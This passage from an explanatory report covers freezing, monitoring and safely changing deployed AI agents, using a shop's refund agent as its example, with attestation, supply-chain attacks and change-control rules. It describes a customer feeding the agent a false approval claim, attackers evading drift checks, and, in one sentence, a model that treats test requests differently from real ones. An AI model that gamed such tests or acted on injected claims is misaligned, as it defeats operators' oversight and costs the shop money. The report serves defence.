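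2. When a server starts, its security hardware loads a signed list of all the code that may run there. Nobody can add to the list while the server is running.
3. The server produces an attestation of its software, tied to its public key.
4. The user's device checks the server's certificate and compares the attested measurements with the public log.
5. If they match a logged release, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.

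A server with altered software would therefore receive no requests it could read, unless it could fake its attestation. Apple also left out remote shells and debugging tools, so its engineers can't log in and repair a server by hand, even during an outage. On an ordinary server, an engineer might use that access to make a quick change that nobody records.

PCC combines several layers of a frozen deployment, but some things can still change. Apple's security guide has an appendix on services that administrators can reconfigure while a server is running, according to the contents list reproduced by ConductAtlas. The prompt also arrives with each request, so the server's attestation doesn't cover it. An agent operator that wanted to attest to its prompts and skills would have to build them into the measured image. If the agent instead fetched its prompt from a database after starting, the attestation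 would stay valid even after someone edited the prompt.

Users still depend on Apple. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple could sign a harmful release itself, although the log would keep a permanent record of it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update becomes available. Devices may therefore trust a release for weeks before outside researchers can inspect it.

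### PCC on Google Cloud and similar services

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including those where a model uses tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the same requirements apply there, but that the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. Apple still decides which software its devices trust. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple was still running its own servers alongside Google's, and that an updated security guide was due later that year.

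The Google version uses Intel's TDX, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the company running the server. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop, an attack on TDX that researchers published in September. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to insert a circuit board that costs less than $200 to build. The researchers could then overwrite the measurement taken when a virtual machine started, so that a machine under an attacker's control could pass as a trusted one.

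A second attack, Mior, produced false attestations on a similar AMD technology. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one. They needed control of the server's management software and its BIOS, the software that starts the hardware. AMD planned to send server makers a firmware fix in December.

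Neither report describes a successful attack on PCC. Apple says it doesn't rely on this kind of memory protection alone. It keeps a ledger of the Google hardware in use, and for components that could leak user data, it bases attestation on hardware from at least two independent vendors. An attacker would presumably have to defeat both. But the attacks show that attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it, and that someone who runs the data centre is in a much better position to fake it than an outsider.

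Google launched a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it powers features on Pixel phones, including summaries of recordings. The service also uses attestation, and NCC Group (2025) examined parts of the system for Google, including the log for checking its software. Google's technical brief on the first release describes deeper independent verification as future work. An audit covers only the version examined, whereas Apple's devices check the server's software when they send a request.

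### Hosted models and remote tools

Few operators can freeze the model itself. Providers commonly offer a model under a general name, which they later point to newer releases, and a dated name, which they keep for one version. Using the dated name prevents a routine upgrade from changing the refund agent. But a dated name is a weaker pin than a digest, because the operator can't check the model's files. The provider may also change the software around the model, such as its safety filters, without changing the name. When the provider retires the old version, the operator has to move to another one even if it hasn't finished testing.

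An operator that needs a stronger guarantee can run a model whose weights are public and pin those files by digest. It then has to pay for suitable hardware and do without models available only from their providers. A provider could also offer evidence that a hosted model has not changed. The technical basis for this exists, since Apple protects the model files on its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers with the same integrity checks as the code.

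Remote tools leave a similar gap. Suppose the refund agent uses another company's service to check customers' addresses. That service could start storing the addresses without changing the tool's definition. The shop could run its own copy of the tool inside the frozen image, if the supplier allows it. Otherwise, the shop can limit what the service could store by sending only the postcode when that is enough.

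### Flaws and hostile input

Freezing a deployment also preserves its flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in the software that prepares PCC servers at startup. An attacker who could supply a server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect some of the server's operating data to an outside machine. A digest check on each software package might have prevented this, but the check was optional. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, Apple describes the flaw more narrowly, saying that an attacker with a privileged position on the network might have been able to obtain sensitive information.

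The flawed software was an official release, so attestation would have correctly confirmed that a server was running it. Apple's openness still helped, because the researcher found the flaw with tools that Apple provides for testing PCC software. Apple paid a $150,000 reward and fixed the flaw in a new release.

Flaws can also survive for years in software beneath the agent. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports a critical weakness in the firmware that starts many computers. Attackers can use it to bypass Secure Boot, which is supposed to let only trusted software start. An operator who has pinned every file in a container may still depend on firmware like this, so frozen deployments need updates too.

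Hostile input can cause harm without any change to the deployment. A customer could report that a parcel arrived broken and falsely claim that a manager has already approved the refund. If the agent accepts the claim, the shop loses money even though every digest still matches. Freezing prevents the agent from saving the claim in a skill, so the next customer's conversation starts with the original procedure. But the agent could still save the claim in its memory if the operator lets it write general lessons there.

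The refund service's limits cap the loss at $5,000 an hour (50 refunds of $100). They would work equally well if the cause were a flaw in the prompt or a bad model update. For this agent, they may be more useful than several of the freezing layers, because they work even if no one anticipated the threat.

### Drift detection

Where an operator can't prevent a change, it can try to notice one quickly. Drift detection compares the running agent with a record of the approved version:

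1. At release, the operator records the digests of the agent's files and tool definitions, along with its settings, permissions and model version.
2. A separate program regularly collects the same information from the running agent.
3. If anything differs, the program alerts someone, stops the agent or replaces it with a fresh copy of the approved image.

The record and the program have to be out of the agent's reach. The program also needs the settings the agent is using, which may differ from those in the agent's files. Watching for reloads is not enough. In OpenClaw, some edited settings enter the running configuration without triggering a reload action, and parts of the software start using the new values when they next read them.

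The longer the time between checks, the more damage a change can do. If the shop checks the refund agent once an hour and somebody alters it at a random moment, the altered version runs for 30 minutes on average before a check finds it. At the refund service's maximum rate, that would cost $2,500. Checking every five minutes would reduce the average loss to about $200. An attacker who restores the original files before the next check can avoid detection. The attack on Google's Dialogflow also showed that altered code can keep running after someone restores the approved text. Replacing the agent with a fresh copy every day would remove many such changes, even if nobody had noticed them.

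For hosted models and remote tools, the operator has no files to compare and has to test behaviour instead. It can send the same test requests every day and look for changes in the answers. Suppose an update makes the refund agent approve 5% of a type of request that it used to always refuse. Running 59 independent tests of that type would have a 95% chance of showing at least one wrong approval, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Even a much larger set of tests would probably miss a model or tool that misbehaves only for one customer, or one that treats test requests differently from real ones.

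## How can a running agent be changed safely?

The strongest case against freezing everything is that flaws need quick fixes, and an operator has to be able to cut a misbehaving agent's access at once. If the shop's refund agent started paying fraudulent claims at the refund service's limit of $5,000 an hour, and a new release took two days, the shop could lose $240,000 while it waited.

PolicyLayer's *What is Policy Hot Reload?* argues for updating an agent's permissions without a restart. The company sells a gateway that checks each MCP tool call against a set of rules. New rules apply from the next call, so a security engineer can restrict an agent within seconds without ending anyone's session. PolicyLayer is promoting its own product, but the point is sound, because an operator whose only option is to shut down the whole agent may hesitate while thousands of customers are using it.

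Attackers also exploit flaws much sooner than they used to, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Press coverage of the report puts the average time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that the average attack starts a week before a patch exists. Until there is a patch, an operator can still take away the agent's access to the vulnerable tool.

The US government has also tightened its deadlines for fixing flaws. In June 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports a three-day limit for some flaws. The criteria include whether a flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to be using it and whether they can automate the attack. FedRAMP (2026), the programme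 that authorises cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

An operator may need to restrict an agent within seconds, but can usually take hours or days to correct it. The operator can therefore have a very fast process for restrictions and a more careful one for all other changes.

### From proposal to rollback

Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to stop asking for photographs of broken items that cost less than $20. A controlled change would go through these steps:

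1. **Proposal.** An employee writes the new procedure as a new version with its own digest, and notes what should change and what should stay the same. The live version remains untouched.
2. **Review.** A second person compares the old and new text and approves that digest. The agent software refuses any version without an approval. In Claude Code, a ConfigChange hook could do part of this job.
3. **Tests.** Automated tests check the new behaviour and the old behaviour that should survive, such as refusing a $500 claim that has no photograph.
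4. **Staged release.** The new version handles 5% of new sessions while the operator compares its results with the rest.
5. **Old sessions.** Conversations that began under the old version finish under it.
6. **Log.** Every refund's record includes the digest of the version that issued it, along with the model and permissions in force.
7. **Rollback.** If something goes wrong, the operator sends new sessions to the previous version, which it has kept.

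The second step works only if no one can bypass it, as xAI found in May 2025. For an urgent correction, the operator might let one person release a change and have a colleague review it later that day. The operator would then need to track how often staff use this exception, because if half of all edits go through it, it has become the normal process.

Letting old sessions finish avoids mixing old and new instructions in one conversation. But after an emergency fix, an old session could keep misbehaving for hours. One solution is to keep a session's instructions fixed but check its permissions again at every tool call. PolicyLayer says its gateway judges each call by one complete version of the rules, either the old or the new. The operator can also end any session more than, say, a day old.

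Rollback also has limits. It doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid, and lessons the new version saved to memory can still influence the old one. If each memory includes the digest of the version that wrote it, the operator can find and delete those lessons. The old version may also contain the flaw that the change fixed. Rollback doesn't remove malware either. Cursor's *Security notice* warned users of the tampered Claude Code extension that scripts it had installed could keep running after they uninstalled it.

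### What a staged release can detect

Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 sessions a day, and the new version makes a wrong payment in 2% of them. A full release would cause about 40 wrong payments on the first day. If only 5% of sessions go to the new version, it handles 100 that day and makes about two wrong payments. The chance of at least one is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), though somebody still has to notice it.

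Trials usually miss rarer faults. If one session in 1,000 goes wrong, a trial of 100 sessions has about a 10% chance of including a faulty one. Small losses of quality are also hard to detect. If the share of satisfactory answers falls from 90% to 87%, the operator needs about 1,800 sessions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. That would take 18 days at 100 sessions a day, and few operators would wait that long to release a change to the photograph rule.

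A malicious edit can also appear harmless throughout the trial if, for example, it affects only orders placed after a certain date. A reviewer who reads the text of the edit is more likely to catch this than someone who watches the results.

If the operator chooses the 5% by assigning each session at random, a customer whom one version refuses can open a new chat and try the other. Assigning each customer to one version avoids this.

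### Removing permissions at once and adding them after approval

Mistakenly removing an agent's permission usually causes an outage, while mistakenly adding one can cause an irreversible loss. Operators can therefore let one person remove a permission immediately but require approval before anyone adds one.

OpenClaw treats commands on paired devices, which it calls nodes, roughly this way. A node might be a phone whose camera the agent can use. Under OpenClaw's *Node command policy*, a command works only if the node offers it, the node's approved set includes it, and the Gateway's rules allow it. If a node starts offering more commands, the Gateway stores a pending request and blocks the new commands until the owner approves them, according to *Node pairing*. Commands that were already approved keep working in the meantime. A node can stop offering a command without approval.

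By default, however, the Gateway automatically approves the initial commands of a node on the same machine, or of one whose identity it can verify by logging in to it. The approval rule also depends on correct code. OSV's *Node Pairing Reconnect Command Escalation Bypasses operator.admin Scope Requirement* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-42432, that let a paired node reconnect with more commands, including ones that run programs, without the required new approval.

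Deleting an entry from a permissions list can give an agent more access. In OpenClaw, the list of forbidden commands overrides the list of allowed ones. If an owner approved contact search on a phone and later forbade it, deleting the entry from the forbidden list lets the agent search the contacts again. According to the documentation, this takes effect immediately and needs no new approval, because the original approval still applies.

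A better test is whether the change lets the agent do anything new without a person's agreement. Let A be the set of actions the agent can complete without that agreement before the change, and A′ the set afterwards. The change is a restriction only if A′ ⊆ A. Deleting an approval prompt, a fraud-checking hook or an entry in a list of forbidden actions fails this test.

A change that only removes abilities can still make an agent behave worse. Suppose the shop cuts off the refund agent's access to past orders after a data leak. The agent can no longer see whether it has already refunded a parcel, so it may pay twice. Removing its tool for passing difficult cases to staff could leave it to decide them alone. Operators can test a few reduced versions in advance, such as one that answers questions but pays no refunds. During an incident, they can then switch to one of these without working out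 the side effects under pressure.

AlexClaw's *Dynamic Hot-Loading*, the documentation of a small agent project, describes a stricter rule. The owner has to enter a one-time code to load, reload or unload any skill through the running system. This makes it harder for an intruder to remove a protective skill unnoticed, but it also prevents an automatic monitor from unloading a harmful skill while the owner is asleep.

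### How long to wait before installing an update

Operators usually can't read every line of an outside publisher's update, but they can wait before installing it, which gives others time to find malicious code. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists how long malicious packages were available in five attacks.

| Attack | Time available | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Half an hour | May 2026 |
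| Bitwarden CLI | About an hour and a half | April 2026 |
| axios | Two to three hours | March 2026 |
| Nx s1ngularity | Four to five hours | August 2025 |
| node-ipc | Under a day | May 2026 |

A one-day delay would have avoided all five, but checking provenance would not have, because several of the malicious packages had valid attestations. A malicious package can do widespread harm within a few hours. Google helped customers in 13 countries after the axios attack. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) found that half of the organisations it studied used at least one package within a day of its release.

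Other evidence supports a longer wait. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites an analysis by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. Tassio (2026) used GitHub's database of security advisories to study how long it took to detect malware, and recommends waiting eight days.

These figures leave out malware that nobody has found, so they make detection look faster than it is. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a credential-stealing package that had been on PyPI since March 2021 and was downloaded 37,100 times before it was discovered in November 2024. The evidence is less encouraging for skills than for packages. The harmful Paperclip skills stayed up for about three weeks, so a one-week delay would not have been enough. Datadog also expects patient attackers to keep their malware inactive until the usual waiting period has passed.

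A 24-hour delay should have kept out the tampered Claude Code extension, which affected at most 5,000 users by Cursor's count, but only if it was counted from the right time. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the attacker put the tampered copies directly on the cache that served the marketplace. If a copy carried an older release date, a delay counted from that date would have let it through. Counting from when the operator's systems first detected the digest would be safer.

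Dates can mislead even without an attack. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, dates one kind of component by when its author saved the code. *Package managers need to cool down* points out that a version saved 100 days ago but released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day delay.

The cost of waiting 24 hours is that every urgent patch arrives a day late. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common each danger is. Let:

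- m be the yearly chance of a malicious update that others would find during the delay
- u be the number of urgent patches a year
- D be the delay in days
- r be the daily chance that an attacker exploits a flaw while the patch waits

If both kinds of attack do about the same damage, waiting is worthwhile when m > u × D × r. For example, if m is 1% and the operator gets five urgent patches a year, a one-day delay is worthwhile as long as r is below 0.2%. These numbers are illustrative, and r varies too much between flaws for one delay to suit every update. If attackers are already using a flaw widely, r may be far above 0.2%. If the developer fixed the flaw months before anyone published it, as Anthropic did with Plugin4Shell, waiting a day adds very little risk.

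Most tools handle this by making exceptions. Dependabot now waits three days by default but exempts security fixes. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes the security company's own one-week delay, which its developers may waive for a release that fixes a known flaw. Without such an exception, a federal agency with a one-week delay would miss CISA's three-day deadline. The exception should depend on an independent advisory, because an attacker can label a malicious release a security fix.

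Few projects had chosen to delay dependency updates by spring 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had set a delay. Another project had tried to, but used the wrong name for the setting, so its updates weren't delayed. Of the general delays that projects set, 64.3% were seven days. The study didn't measure whether the delays had stopped any attacks.

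*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who delay updates depend on others to install them first and suffer the consequences. This is partly true, but some malicious updates are discovered without harming anyone. PyPI (2026) recommends a delay, for example three days, to give security researchers and its administrators time to respond to malware reports. The objection is stronger for skills, because fewer people inspect them and their harm may appear only when they are used.

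Delaying updates doesn't help with a remote tool, because its owner can change the server for everyone at once and the operator has no older copy to keep using. Some delays are also short and easily bypassed. The code editor VS Code holds back automatic extension updates for only two hours by default, and it skips the delay for some trusted publishers and for anyone who installs an extension by hand.

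### Approving a range of changes in advance

Reviewing every edit separately is slow when many are alike. A reviewer can instead approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each one must pass.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its final guidance on plans for devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly, and any change that is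 outside it or fails its criteria needs a new submission.

A plan for the refund agent might let support staff set the photograph threshold anywhere from $0 to $50, as long as the tests pass at the chosen value. Staff could then raise it from $20 to $35 without a new review, but would need one to raise it to $60. This works because the range is narrow and the effect is easy to test. A plan that allowed "improvements to tone" would be much weaker, since edits to an agent's persona can affect its behaviour more than edits to its safety instructions.

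The EU AI Act contains a similar idea. When a provider substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, it must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee or plan for it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented aren't substantial modifications. A customer that substantially modifies a provider's high-risk system can take on the provider's duties.

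The Act doesn't specify how large a prompt edit has to be to count. Changing the greeting in a job-interview agent almost certainly wouldn't count, but adding a rule for rejecting candidates might. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

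### Binding rules and advice

SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers most of the steps in a change, from proposal to rollback. CM-3 requires organisations to review proposed changes for their effects on security, record the decisions and keep the records. An addition to it, CM-3(2), requires testing before a change is complete. CM-4 covers analysing a change's effects, and CM-5 restricts who can make one. CM-2(3) requires organisations to keep earlier configurations for rollback. The optional CM-5(4) requires two people to authorise a change, but NIST doesn't include it in any of its standard sets of controls.

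CM-3 also lets each organisation decide which types of change the control covers. An organisation that lists code but leaves out prompts and skills could technically comply while its staff edit live prompts freely.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, gives more specific guidance on agents in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The supply chain entry, ASI04, covers tools, plugins and prompts loaded while an agent runs. OWASP's recommendations include pinning these by digest, releasing changes in stages with automatic rollback, and having an emergency switch that disables a compromised component everywhere. In the entry on rogue agents, ASI10, OWASP also recommends having ways to shut an agent down quickly. OWASP's separate list for MCP classifies rug pulls as a form of tool poisoning.

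| Provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Section 515C of the US law on medical devices, which lets manufacturers make authorised changes without a new submission | Binding law for all types of device, as the FDA has explained |
| FDA guidance on plans for AI devices | Advice, though a manufacturer that relies on an authorised plan has to follow it |
| EU AI Act rules on substantial modification | Law, but on the postponed timetable the high-risk duties don't apply yet |
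| CISA's directive on security updates | Binding on US federal civilian agencies |
| FedRAMP's matching rules | Mandatory by 7 December 2026 for the cloud services it covers |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Required for US federal systems, with controls that depend on the system's risk level, and voluntary for most others |
| OWASP's lists | Advice |

None of the binding rules in the table would normally apply to a private shop's refund agent, unless a contract imposed them.
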